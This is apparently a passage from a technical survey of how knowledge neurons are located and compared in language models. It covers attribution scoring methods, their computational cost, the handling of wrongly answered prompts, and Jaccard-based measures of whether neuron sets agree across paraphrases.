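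Other rules give sets of very different sizes. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons, compared with an average of about four per fact in Dai and colleagues' study. The models, questions and scoring methods all differ, so we can't attribute the gap to the threshold alone. But the size of a neuron set is a poor guide to how many neurons a model uses unless the threshold is reported with it.

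### Conductance

All the methods so far change a neuron's activation directly. Another approach changes the *input*, for example by gradually blending the representation of "France" into that of "Ireland", and lets the model recompute every activation. The activations then change unevenly, and one neuron's activation may stay constant for most of the path and then jump.

There are two ways to score a neuron on such a path. Divide the path into K steps, and let aₖ be the neuron's activation at step k and gₖ the gradient there. Then

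integrated gradients = [(a_K − a₀) / K] · Σₖ gₖ

conductance = Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

with k running from 0 to K − 1. Integrated gradients gives every gradient the same weight. Conductance weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moves during that step.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that the difference can reverse a ranking. In the paper's example, the output is the sum of two branches, here called A and B, and the input moves from 0 to 3. The table divides the path into thirds.

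| Part of the path | A moves by | Gradient for A | B moves by | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Second third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Last third | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch A makes its largest move just when the output ignores it. Its true contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, while B contributes 1/3 three times, or 1. Conductance gives exactly these numbers. Integrated gradients multiplies A's total movement of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3, which gives 10/9, and gives B 3 × 1/3 = 1. It therefore ranks A first, although B contributes more. (The published proof prints the two integrated-gradients scores as 10/3 and 3, three times too large, but their order is right.)

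The general theorem concerns what Wu and colleagues call additive order preservation. If the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance gives one branch a larger absolute score than another exactly when its contribution is larger in absolute value. Integrated gradients on the same path does not guarantee this. Real transformers aren't sums of separate branches, because later layers mix what earlier ones produce. Wu and colleagues argue that the property is still a minimum requirement, since each layer adds its output to a running total and any smooth function is approximately a sum for small enough changes.

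Dai and colleagues move the activation itself in equal steps, so aₖ₊₁ − aₖ is constant and the two formulas coincide. The same is true of SAIG. The theorem therefore does not count against either method, but it matters to researchers who move the input instead, as is common in work on circuits.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether conductance gives more stable results than integrated gradients. They used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on three tasks: matching a verb to its subject, working out which of two people receives an object, and completing a range of years. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task. They found a circuit for each sample and measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped, treating each template separately. The circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with integrated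 gradients.

A method could achieve perfect overlap by always choosing the same components, whatever the task, so Wu and colleagues also checked how well the conductance circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour. These circuits did about as well as those from integrated gradients, and neither method was consistently better. Conductance thus makes the selection more repeatable without clearly making it more accurate. The test concerned connections between components (such as attention heads and whole feed-forward layers), not individual neurons, and it varied the words in the template's slots but not the template itself. The results therefore don't show whether conductance would also make neuron sets more stable across paraphrases.

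### Newer methods and the cost per fact

In a recent benchmark, Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients with other ways of scoring neurons, using Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of subject-verb agreement prompts. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested them on 40 new pairs, with every other neuron fixed at its average activation. About 200 neurons chosen by a method called RelP reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well.

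RelP treats the model as approximately linear around one prompt by freezing the non-linear parts at the values they take on that prompt. It then computes a single gradient through this simplified model and multiplies it by the neuron's activation. RelP also did better than integrated gradients when both used a zero baseline, the closest match to Dai and colleagues' set-up. The remaining difference is that Arora and colleagues calculated neuron scores from the gap between the model's raw scores for two verbs instead of the probability of one answer.

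In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn the scores by training. At each training step, their method draws a random number k, lets roughly the k highest-scoring components work normally, and replaces the other components' values with their values on a different input. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. They tested it on individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using grammar and arithmetic tasks.

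The learned scores came first on a measure that mostly reflects large sets of neurons. On a measure that gives more weight to small sets, they were better than integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component. Drawing small values of k more often during training put them ahead on this second measure too. The second measure is more relevant to knowledge neurons because searches for them usually end with a handful of neurons, and integrated gradients remains competitive on it.

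The results of these two benchmarks make RelP worth trying for knowledge neurons, but they don't show that it would find better ones from a single prompt. Both benchmarks averaged scores over many prompts for a task, and neither tested neurons on cloze prompts about facts.

The stronger reason to consider it is that it takes less computation. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2024) identified computation as the main obstacle to scoring individual neurons and proposed a score that requires less of it. The table gives the approximate number of times a program has to run the model or compute a gradient for one prompt. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all.

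| Method | BERT-base | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Silence each neuron in turn | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time, 20 steps | 737,280 | 9.2 million |
| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time, 20 steps | 240 | 640 |
| The same with one baseline per token, eight tokens | 1,920 | 5,120 |
| Conductance, 200 steps along an input path | 200 | 200 |
| RelP | 1 | 1 |

The second row is never worth paying for. It approximates what the first row computes exactly, at 20 times the cost.

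The layer-by-layer version is practical for BERT-base. At 13.3 seconds per fact, all 27,738 facts in Dai and colleagues' data would take about 100 hours on one processor. The *knowledge neurons* replication estimates about a day on a decent GPU, including the suppression and amplification tests. For Llama 3 8B, nine paraphrases of one fact require 5,760 gradients through a model more than 70 times the size of BERT-base, while RelP needs only nine. With the same amount of compute, a researcher could use RelP to score more paraphrases.

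## Handling prompts that the model answers wrongly

Integrated gradients scores neurons for the correct answer, such as "Dublin", even on a prompt that the model completes with "Cork". In their 2023 study of multilingual models, Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the method finds the right neurons even when the output is wrong. But they don't compare the neurons found on correctly answered prompts with those found on wrongly answered ones. The scores can also differ greatly in size between the two kinds of prompt.

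### How the score depends on the answer's probability

A language model first computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For the correct answer c,

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

where zₖ is the logit of token k. Taking logarithms gives log p_c = z_c − log Σₖ e^(zₖ). Differentiating this with respect to a neuron's activation w gives

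∂(log p_c)/∂w = ∂z_c/∂w − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂w

The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∂p_c/∂w = p_c · (∂z_c/∂w − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂w)

The bracket compares the neuron's effect on the correct answer's logit with its probability-weighted average effect on all the logits. The factor in front is the correct answer's probability, so every neuron's score is small when that probability is small.

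Suppose that removing a neuron lowers the logit of "Dublin" by 0.5 and changes no other logit. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.62, removing the neuron lowers it to 0.497, so the neuron scores about 0.123. If the probability is 0.004, it falls to 0.0024, and the score is about 0.0016. The second score is about 78 times smaller, although removing the neuron lowers the logit by the same amount in both cases.

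Scores also shrink when the model is nearly certain of the right answer. For a neuron that affects only one logit, the gradient is proportional to p_c(1 − p_c), which peaks when p_c is 0.5. When the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.99, the same neuron scores only 0.006.

Whether the top answer is right makes no other difference. In the earlier table of invented results, "Dublin" had a probability of 0.22 on a correctly answered prompt and 0.24 on a wrongly answered one. The neuron would score 0.074 on the first and 0.079 on the second. A prompt that the model narrowly gets wrong, like this one, is much more similar to a correctly answered prompt than to one on which "Dublin" has a probability of 0.004.

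### What thresholds and averages do to small scores

Dai and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of the prompt's highest score, so some neurons pass however small the scores are. If the highest score is 0.0016, every neuron scoring above 0.00032 passes.

These neurons may not be noise, because the small factor p_c scales all their scores and a relative threshold largely cancels it. But the bracket also changes on such prompts. Suppose a neuron raises the logits of all city names equally. If the likely next words are all cities, the neuron raises "Dublin" no more than its competitors, and its score is close to zero. If the likely next words are instead ones such as "a" or "the", the same neuron raises "Dublin" relative to nearly all of them, and its score can be among the highest. On prompts where the model gives the correct answer little probability, the method may therefore select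 neurons for the general type of answer.

Averaging the raw scores has the opposite problem, because a few prompts dominate the result. Suppose a fact has four prompts, and the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.62 on the first and 0.004 on each of the other three. Neuron A adds 0.5 to the logit for "Dublin" on the first prompt only, and neuron B adds 0.5 on each of the other three. A's average score is 0.031 and B's is 0.0012, so A ranks far higher although B acts on more prompts.

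Dividing each prompt's scores by their maximum or their sum reverses this ranking. If A and B each have the highest score on the prompts where they act, dividing by the maximum gives A an average of 0.25 and B an average of 0.75, because A acts on the one prompt where the model expresses the fact and B acts on the three where it barely does. Cao and colleagues normalise each prompt's scores this way, layer by layer, before averaging them.

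Dai and colleagues' filter also weights each prompt equally. At their starting threshold of 70%, a neuron must appear in the sets for at least seven of nine prompts. If three wrongly answered prompts yield other neurons, the filter excludes a neuron that appears in the sets for all six remaining prompts.

Scores may also be spread more evenly across neurons when a prompt is weak, meaning that it barely moves the model towards the expected answer. Wu and colleagues scored connections between components in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and found that the top connections accounted for a smaller share of the total score on weak prompts. If neurons behave the same way, more of them will pass a threshold set relative to the maximum score, and weak prompts will contribute larger sets of neurons despite providing little information about the fact.

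### Choosing what to attribute

The correct answer's probability is only one possible target. The table compares five targets for the neuron that adds 0.5 to the logit of "Dublin". The last column shows the case where the model answers "Cork" with a probability of 0.60.

| Target | Question | Score with "Dublin" at 0.62 | Score with "Dublin" at 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | How much probability does the neuron add to "Dublin"? | 0.123 | 0.0016 |
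| Probability of the model's own answer | How much does it add to whatever the model answers? | 0.123 | −0.0009 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | By what proportion does it raise "Dublin"? | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Logit of the correct answer | How much does it add to the raw score of "Dublin"? | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logit of "Dublin" minus logit of "Cork" | How much does it favour "Dublin" over "Cork"? | 0.50 | 0.50 |

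The probability of the correct answer is easy to interpret on one prompt but hard to compare across prompts, for the reasons above. It can also change without changing the model's answer. According to a University of Toronto page on *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, editing knowledge neurons shifted probabilities considerably, but not enough to change the model's predictions.

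Attributing the probability of the model's own answer is useful for studying errors. A course notebook by Potts applies integrated gradients to the labels that a sentiment classifier predicts, then examines its errors by true and predicted label. For locating a fact, however, this target mixes neurons for different answers. If the model answers "Dublin" to one paraphrase and "Cork" to another, the two neuron sets will tend to differ simply because the target changed. In their study of state capitals, Arora and colleagues avoid committing to one answer by attributing the sum of the five highest logits. That sum includes the correct answer only if it is among the top five, and it doesn't separate the neurons behind each candidate.

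Using the **log-probability** as the target removes the factor p_c and leaves only the bracket, but doubling a probability from 0.00001 to 0.00002 then counts as much as doubling it from 0.3 to 0.6. The method in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* scores a neuron by how much it increases the log-probability, and it outperformed seven other methods on three measures. This result gives some support for the target but doesn't show how well it works on wrongly answered prompts.

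Scoring a neuron by its effect on the logit avoids the softmax, but a neuron that adds 0.5 to every logit scores 0.5 without changing any probability. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al.) describes a related case, "entropy neurons", which effectively scale the logits down and so make the model less confident. These neurons can get large logit scores without being related to a particular fact.

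Entropy neurons are also a problem for the probability target. Suppose a neuron halves all the logits, and "Dublin" and "Cork" are the only candidates. If the logits without the neuron are 2 for "Dublin" and 1 for "Cork", the neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.73 to 0.62 and scores −0.11. If they are 1 and 2, it raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.27 to 0.38 and scores +0.11. The neuron only reduces confidence, but it could be mistaken for a knowledge neuron on the prompt that the model answers wrongly.

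**Difference between two answers.** Subtracting one answer's logit from another's cancels any change that adds the same amount to both. Arora and colleagues use this difference as the target for singular and plural verbs, and *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) finds neurons behind social bias by attributing the gap between a model's outputs for two demographic groups. Using the difference doesn't solve the problem of entropy neurons, because halving both logits also halves the difference, whichever answer has the higher logit.

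The difference also requires a competing answer. If the model answers correctly, the given answer is the correct one and the difference is zero, so a researcher has to use a runner-up. If one paraphrase produces "Cork" and another "Belfast", their scores are measured against different competitors. Using the same competitor for every paraphrase fixes this. Causal models may also continue with "a" or "the", and the difference between "Dublin" and "the" is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of the fact.

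Comparing only two answers can miss a shift in probability to a third. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) used integrated gradients to find neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B predict gender from stereotypes, and set the top 50 to zero. On stereotypical prompts, the expected answer's share of the probability among three candidates fell from 68% to 47%. The opposite gender's share also fell, from 29% to 24%, while the neutral answer's share rose from 3% to 29%. The gap between the two genders narrowed by about 16 points, but that figure alone doesn't show that the probability both genders lost went to the neutral answer.

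Some studies of circuits measure the change in the whole probability distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which avoids having to choose an answer. Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with the divergence and used the difference between probabilities instead.

Log-probability seems the best default for comparing paraphrases. It removes the factor that makes scores incomparable, is unaffected by changes that shift every logit equally, and doesn't need a competing answer. But it gives weak prompts more influence than strong ones, so it needs a rule for excluding or down-weighting the weak prompts.

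### What the main studies did

Dai and colleagues don't describe removing prompts that the model answers wrongly. According to the instructions for their own code, also called *knowledge neurons*, one command calculates scores "for all the facts". This suggests that they kept every prompt, although the program could still filter some out.

The replication's script, *pararel_evaluate.py*, uses every paraphrase of a fact in the search, with the true answer as the target. When it later tests the neurons, it records whether the model's top answer was correct before and after changing them, but it doesn't exclude prompts on this basis. The *knowledge neurons* repository includes the detailed results, so a researcher could compare the effects on correctly and wrongly answered prompts without running the model again. However, the script saves only one combined neuron set per fact, so a researcher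 couldn't tell from the results which neurons the search selected for each paraphrase.

The script divides each change in probability by the starting probability, and Dai and colleagues also report relative changes. Removing the example neuron would count as a 20% fall when "Dublin" starts at 0.62 and a 39% fall when it starts at 0.004. Weak prompts therefore have more influence on the test, although strong prompts have more influence on the search. Amplification makes this worse because a relative increase has no fixed upper limit. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as 900%, so a few such prompts can dominate an average.

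Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in circuits. They measured the difference between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's, divided by the full model's behaviour. This error reached 20 for one prompt, although most prompts with the same template had low values. Extreme values usually came from prompts on which the full model's behaviour was close to zero. Before the division, the difference tended to be smaller on these prompts.

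Chen and colleagues (2023) measured success by dividing the change in probability for the fact by the change for an unrelated fact, and excluded cases in which either change was extremely high. They took these cases to reflect facts that the model had not mastered, but gave no cut-off. This filter depends on the result of the test rather than the model's answer. A very large change for an unrelated fact may mean that the selected neurons are not specific, so the filter may exclude cases that the measure should penalise.

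Cao and colleagues don't describe filtering out prompts that the model answers wrongly, and neither do Chen and colleagues in *Knowledge Localization*. Chen and colleagues speculate that the facts whose neuron sets agree across wordings may be the ones the model has mastered. If so, prompts with wrong answers could explain part of the disagreement they measured. Repeating their analysis with only correctly answered prompts would test this directly.

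### Dropping, weighting or separating the prompts

The simplest policy is to drop every prompt that the model answers wrongly. This leaves only scores from prompts on which the model states the fact, which is reasonable when the aim is to find neurons to edit. But dropping the others biases the sample in several ways.

Keeping only the facts that a model gets right with every template favours easy facts. With BERT-large, this filter would discard about 70% of ParaRel. If well-known facts have more stable neurons, set agreement will be higher for the remaining facts than for facts in general. Any figure for the remaining facts should therefore be reported with the number of facts discarded.

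Dropping the prompts that the model answers wrongly may also leave prompts that are too similar. If the model answers only the plainest wordings correctly, filtering by paraphrase loses much of the syntactic variety it needs. Two remaining prompts also provide much weaker evidence of agreement than nine.

A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the model has used the fact. If a template makes the model answer "English" for almost any subject, the model will be right about many official languages. The rule would also drop the near miss with "Dublin" at 0.24 but keep the correct answer at 0.22. A minimum probability for the correct answer would treat the two alike.

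Weighting prompts by the probability of the correct answer avoids a sharp cut-off. Averaging raw probability scores already does this implicitly, since each gradient equals the log-probability gradient multiplied by p_c. It is better to make the weights explicit by computing log-probability scores and multiplying each prompt's scores by a chosen weight. For example, a prompt could have a weight of 1 if the correct answer has a probability of at least 0.1, and a proportionally lower weight below that. "Dublin" at 0.62 and at 0.24 would then both have a weight of 1, and "Dublin" at 0.004 a weight of 0.04. The value of 0.1 is arbitrary, so the ranking needs checking with a higher and a lower value.

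The third policy is to analyse the wrongly answered prompts separately. This is the most informative policy for understanding inconsistency, because dropping these prompts would remove the cases being studied. The analysis needs separate groups for near misses, prompts for which the model ranks the correct answer far down the list, and prompts that it continues with a word such as "the".

For each wrongly answered prompt, a researcher can score the neurons once for the correct answer, "Dublin", and once for the model's answer, "Cork". If the neurons that score highest for "Dublin" match those from correctly answered prompts, the model may be using the same neurons while others make "Cork" more likely. If they don't match, the wording may not activate those neurons, or the model may use different ones to support "Dublin". Scoring both answers doubles the computation for these prompts.

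## Measuring whether different paraphrases select the same neurons

Once each prompt for a fact has its own neuron set, a researcher can compare the sets. The usual measure is the Jaccard index. For two sets A and B, it is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index runs from 0, when the sets share no neurons, to 1, when they are identical. Its values tend to look lower than expected. For example, two sets of equal size that share half their neurons have an index of 1/3, because the denominator counts the unmatched neurons of both sets.

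Most facts have more than two prompts. For these, Chen and colleagues define a KN-Consistency Score in *Knowledge Localization*, where KN stands for knowledge neuron. The strict form counts the neurons that appear in every set, and the relaxed form counts those that appear in more than one. Both divide by the number of different neurons in all the sets together. Here is an example with four prompts:

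| Prompt | Neurons selected |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 | A, B, E |
| 4 | A, F, G |

The four sets contain seven different neurons. Only A is in every set, so the strict score is 1/7, or 0.14. Only A and B are in more than one set, so the relaxed score is 2/7, or 0.29. A third measure, the mean Jaccard index over the six pairs of prompts, is 0.35. With only two prompts, all three measures are the same.

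Chen and colleagues use the relaxed form for their results. Under this form, a neuron that the method misses on one prompt can still count, so a low relaxed score is stronger evidence of disagreement than a low strict score.

### How much the neuron sets disagree

Chen and colleagues computed the score for 27,610 facts from 36 ParaRel relations in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They repeated the analysis with three methods of scoring neurons: Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients, an adapted form of sequential integrated gradients, and AMIG. They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1, meaning that fewer than one in ten of the neurons found for the fact were selected for more than one prompt.

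The table gives their results with Dai and colleagues' method, except for the last column, which covers all three methods. The mean for all facts is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Inconsistent facts | Mean score, inconsistent facts | Mean score, other facts | Mean score, all facts | Inconsistent under all three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 42% |
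| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 77% |

Even for facts that score above the cut-off for consistency, about four in five neurons appear on only one prompt. The cut-off therefore separates low scores from very low ones, and the facts above it don't fit the idea of a fixed set of neurons per fact much better than the facts below it.

The percentages also depend on the cut-off. As an alternative to 0.1, Chen and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks the value that best divides a set of numbers into two groups. It gave cut-offs of 0.146 for GPT-2, 0.170 for Llama 2 and 0.080 for Llama 3, and the shares of inconsistent facts became 59%, 79% and 77%. With these cut-offs, Llama 3 no longer looks less consistent than Llama 2, although its mean score is half as high. Otsu's method returns a cut-off even when the scores form a single continuous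 spread, so it can't show that there are two kinds of fact.

Chen and colleagues also tried cut-offs from 0.04 to 0.80 and found inconsistent facts at every one. But any cut-off above the lowest score will classify some facts as inconsistent, so this result is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Their significance test has a similar flaw. They divided the facts into two groups by consistency score and used a t-test to check whether the groups' scores differed. The t-statistics ranged from 105 to 236, but groups formed this way necessarily differ in consistency. Splitting 27,610 random numbers between 0 and 1 at the midpoint gives a t-statistic of about 288. A meaningful test would compare the groups on a measure that wasn't used to form them, as the study's editing experiments do.

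Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. Chen and colleagues' published examples include "Joe Torre plays in __ position", which is unsuitable for causal models such as GPT-2 and Llama because the blank isn't at the end. Other prompts, such as those about which countries border Ukraine, have several right answers.

### Why the score depends on the number of prompts

Suppose every prompt for a fact selects five neurons, two that are the same for all prompts and three that are unique to that prompt. Two prompts then select eight distinct neurons, and the score is 2/8, or 0.25. Nine prompts select 29, and the score is 2/29, or 0.07, which is below the cut-off of 0.1 even though the two shared neurons are the same as before.

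The relaxed score can also rise as prompts are added. Suppose each prompt instead selects five neurons at random from the same pool of 20, so no neuron is stable. With nine prompts, most neurons in the pool will be selected at least twice.

| How each prompt selects five neurons | Number of prompts | Strict score | Relaxed score | Mean pairwise Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two always the same, three unique to the prompt | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
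| Two always the same, three unique to the prompt | 9 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Five at random from a pool of 20 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Five at random from a pool of 20 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

With nine prompts, the relaxed score for the fact with no stable neuron is more than ten times the score for the fact with two. The mean pairwise Jaccard index ranks the two facts correctly and doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

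This makes the averages for real models hard to interpret. Suppose a fact has nine prompts with neuron sets of equal size and a relaxed score of 0.05, the mean for Llama 3. If the repeated neurons appear in all nine sets, they make up about a third of each set and the mean pairwise Jaccard index is 0.19, which would be decent evidence for a stable core. If each repeated neuron appears in only two sets, the index is about 0.006, which would be evidence against a stable core.

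Differences in score between relations may partly reflect how many templates each one has. If each prompt selected the same two neurons plus three unique to it, the score would be 0.25 for ParaRel's smallest relations, which have 2 templates, and 0.03 for the largest, which have 20. The number of templates can't explain the decline from GPT-2 to Llama 3 if every model was given the same prompts. That decline could still come from larger neuron sets, or from contributions that are spread over more neurons in a larger model.

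### The effect of set size

A difference in size between two sets lowers their Jaccard index, even when one set contains the other. If one prompt selects 4 neurons and another selects the same 4 plus 36 more, the index is only 0.1. A threshold tied to the highest score easily produces such differences in size. In the first section's example, where one higher score shrank the set from four neurons to one, the index between the two sets is 0.25.

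Taking the same number of top-scoring neurons from every prompt removes this problem. But the number is arbitrary, so it's best to repeat the comparison with several, such as 5, 20 and 100. Very small sets make the measure coarse. For two sets of four neurons, the index can only be 0, 0.14, 0.33, 0.6 or 1, and replacing one neuron in one of two identical sets lowers it from 1 to 0.6.

### Low agreement and chance agreement

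An overlap of 3% sounds like no agreement, but random selection from a large model would produce far less. Suppose each of k prompts selects s neurons at random from the model's N neurons. Two sets would then have s²/N neurons in common on average. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of prompts and about ks different neurons in total, so the expected relaxed score is roughly

[k(k − 1)/2 · s²/N] / ks = (k − 1)s / 2N

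For Llama 3 8B, with nine prompts and five neurons each, chance gives a score of about 0.00004, and the inconsistent facts' mean of 0.03 is roughly 700 times higher. Chen and colleagues don't report the size of their neuron sets, but even 500 neurons per prompt would give a chance score of only 0.004. On average, then, different wordings of these facts do select some of the same neurons. (A mean of 0.03 could still include many facts with no overlap at all.)

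Random selection is an easy standard to beat, however. Balogh's general-purpose neurons in GPT-2 scored highly for unrelated answers, and neurons like these would raise the overlap between any two prompts. A more demanding standard comes from prompts about other facts. Four comparisons help to separate the possible reasons for an overlap:

| Prompts compared | Example | Neurons they could have in common |
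|---|---|---|
| Same fact, different templates | "The capital of Ireland is __" and "Ireland's capital is __" | Neurons for the fact, its answer, the relation or any prompt |
| Different facts, same template | "The capital of Ireland is __" and "The capital of France is __" | Neurons for the wording, the relation or any prompt |
| Different facts, different templates, same relation | "The capital of Ireland is __" and "France's capital is __" | Neurons for the relation or any prompt |
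| Different relations | "The capital of Ireland is __" and "Francis Ponge's native language is __" | Neurons for any prompt |

The difference between the first and third rows is the best estimate of how much agreement is due to the fact itself. If it's close to zero, the neurons the paraphrases share are probably not specific to Ireland, even if the raw overlap is high. The difference between the second and third rows estimates the effect of the wording.

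Comparing different facts that have the same answer also distinguishes neurons specific to a fact from neurons that promote the answer word. For example, "Somalia is located in __" and "Kenya is located in __" are both completed by "Africa". A neuron that simply raises the probability of "Africa" would pass every test in the table, but it would be selected for both countries.

### What circuit studies found

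Circuit researchers have compared prompts in a similar way and found anywhere from almost no overlap to a great deal. Wu and colleagues studied how circuits vary with the template. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looked for the circuit behind a model's response to a single prompt. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rate texts. In the table, components are attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and connections are the links between them.

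| Study | Unit | What differs between prompts | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, verb agreement | Connections | Grammatical construction | Almost 0 between two groups of templates |
| Wu and colleagues, code completion | Connections | Surrounding code | 0.21–0.45 |
| Wu and Barez | Connections | Names, places and objects | About 0.3 |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Connections | Wording of the instruction | 0.18–0.75 |
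| Feldhus and colleagues | Components | Wording of the instruction | 0.39–0.86 |

For verb agreement, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 prompts and compared every pair. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits from the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. Random noise in single-prompt scores can't easily explain this, because it would also have lowered the overlap within each group. The choice of threshold doesn't explain it either, since the same two groups appeared when Wu and colleagues compared the ranking of all the connections instead of just the selected ones.

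But their templates aren't paraphrases. The next verb must agree with the first noun in "The senators like to watch television shows and", but with the second noun in "The teachers the parent". The model has to take the information from a different place in each sentence, so it's not surprising that it uses different connections. The circuits for these two sentences had a Jaccard index of 0.13. When Wu and colleagues used the first sentence's circuit on the second sentence, the model came to prefer the wrong verb form. Its preference for the right form, measured as a difference in probability, went from +0.12 to −0.22.

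This suggests that, for factual prompts, large changes in syntax are more likely than synonym substitutions to change which neurons are selected. ParaRel contains both kinds of change, so a single average for each fact hides the difference.

The same team found much more overlap in models trained on code. One task was to close a string with the right quotation mark, and the other was to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's connections, so random circuits would have a Jaccard index of about 0.03. The measured averages were 8 to 17 times higher. In models with fewer non-zero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more. But circuits for the two different tasks also overlapped more, about as much as those for different templates of the quotation-mark task. The extra overlap may therefore come from components that serve many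 purposes, so the comparison with other facts is worth making for knowledge neurons too.

Wu and Barez used sentences in which the model must identify which of two people receives an object. In one, Amy and Laura get a snack and Laura decides to hand it over, so the right answer is "Amy". For one randomly chosen sentence, they compared seven circuits in GPT-2 Small: one from the sentence itself, five from what they call paraphrases, and one averaged over 1,000 sentences. Each circuit had a budget of 500 of the model's 32,491 connections. All seven circuits shared 66 connections, whereas circuits chosen at random would almost certainly share none. Another 23 connections were missing only from the original sentence's circuit, so a researcher who used that sentence alone would have overlooked them.

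This looks like good evidence for a stable core, but it would score only about 0.02 to 0.12 on Chen and colleagues' strict measure, depending on how much the other connections overlap. A paper could therefore present the same data as evidence of either a common core or inconsistency.

This experiment also uses other sentences from the same dataset as its paraphrases, with different names, places and objects. These sentences have different answers, so the closest factual equivalent would be prompts about the capitals of different countries. The 66 connections are more likely to reflect a general method for choosing the right name than anything specific to Amy and Laura.

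### Rewording that keeps the task the same

Feldhus and colleagues come closest to testing true paraphrases. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B to rate sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar, similarity of meaning, or whether one followed from another. They reworded the instructions at two levels. The lighter version changed "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The heavier version also renamed labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:".

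With light rewording, the original and new circuits had 42–75% of their connections in common, as measured by the Jaccard index. With heavier rewording, the range was 18–56%. The overlap in components was higher, at more than 45% in 35 of the 36 comparisons. (The article says that all 36 exceeded 45%, but its table includes one of 38.5%.)

To measure how much overlap to expect without rewording, Feldhus and colleagues split each task's prompts into two random halves and found a circuit for each half. The two circuits typically shared 65–80% of their connections, compared with 24–49% for circuits from different rating tasks and at most 5% for random circuits. Light rewording therefore changed the circuit little more than a new sample of prompts did. In the worst case of heavier rewording, the circuits for two versions of the same task overlapped less than circuits for different tasks usually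 did.

The figure from split halves isn't a strict upper limit, because each half has fewer prompts, which makes its scores noisier. With Gemma-3-12B on the grammar task, two halves of a sample of 145 prompt pairs shared only 35% of their connections, while the original and lightly reworded instructions shared 56%.

Chen and colleagues found that three scoring methods usually agree on which facts are inconsistent, but all three use integrated gradients, so they could be making the same mistakes. On ten prompt pairs, Feldhus and colleagues compared two gradient-based methods with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect. The gradient-based methods shared 21–31% of their connections with each other, but only 2–5% with ACDC. Agreement among similar methods is therefore weak evidence that a different kind of method would find the same units.

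### Comparing results for neurons and circuits

The component figures from Feldhus and colleagues are compatible with the low scores for neurons. A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small contains 3,072 neurons, so two prompts can both rely on the same layer, which counts as perfect agreement between components, and still use entirely different neurons in it.

Larger units also overlap more by chance, because there are fewer to choose from. In the ten-pair comparison, Feldhus and colleagues used a random overlap of about 10% for components and about 0.25% for connections as a benchmark. An overlap of 45% between components is therefore about 4.5 times the benchmark, while the same overlap between connections would be about 180 times the benchmark.

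The overlap also depends on how many units are compared. For Qwen2.5-7B on the similarity task, the overlap after heavier rewording was 18% for the top 50 connections, 32% for the top 100 and 42% for the top 200. Searches for knowledge neurons usually produce far smaller sets, which may be one reason those sets overlap so little across paraphrases.

Feldhus and colleagues averaged the scores over at least 100 prompt pairs before selecting a circuit, which removes much of the noise, while Chen and colleagues selected neurons from one prompt at a time. It would be fairer to average the scores for each of two templates over many facts and compare the results. But this would find neurons for the relation "capital of", not for the capital of Ireland. The only prompts to average over for a single fact are its paraphrases.

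### What to report

The mean pairwise Jaccard index is the best main figure, with the same number of neurons taken from each prompt. The following details make it possible to interpret:

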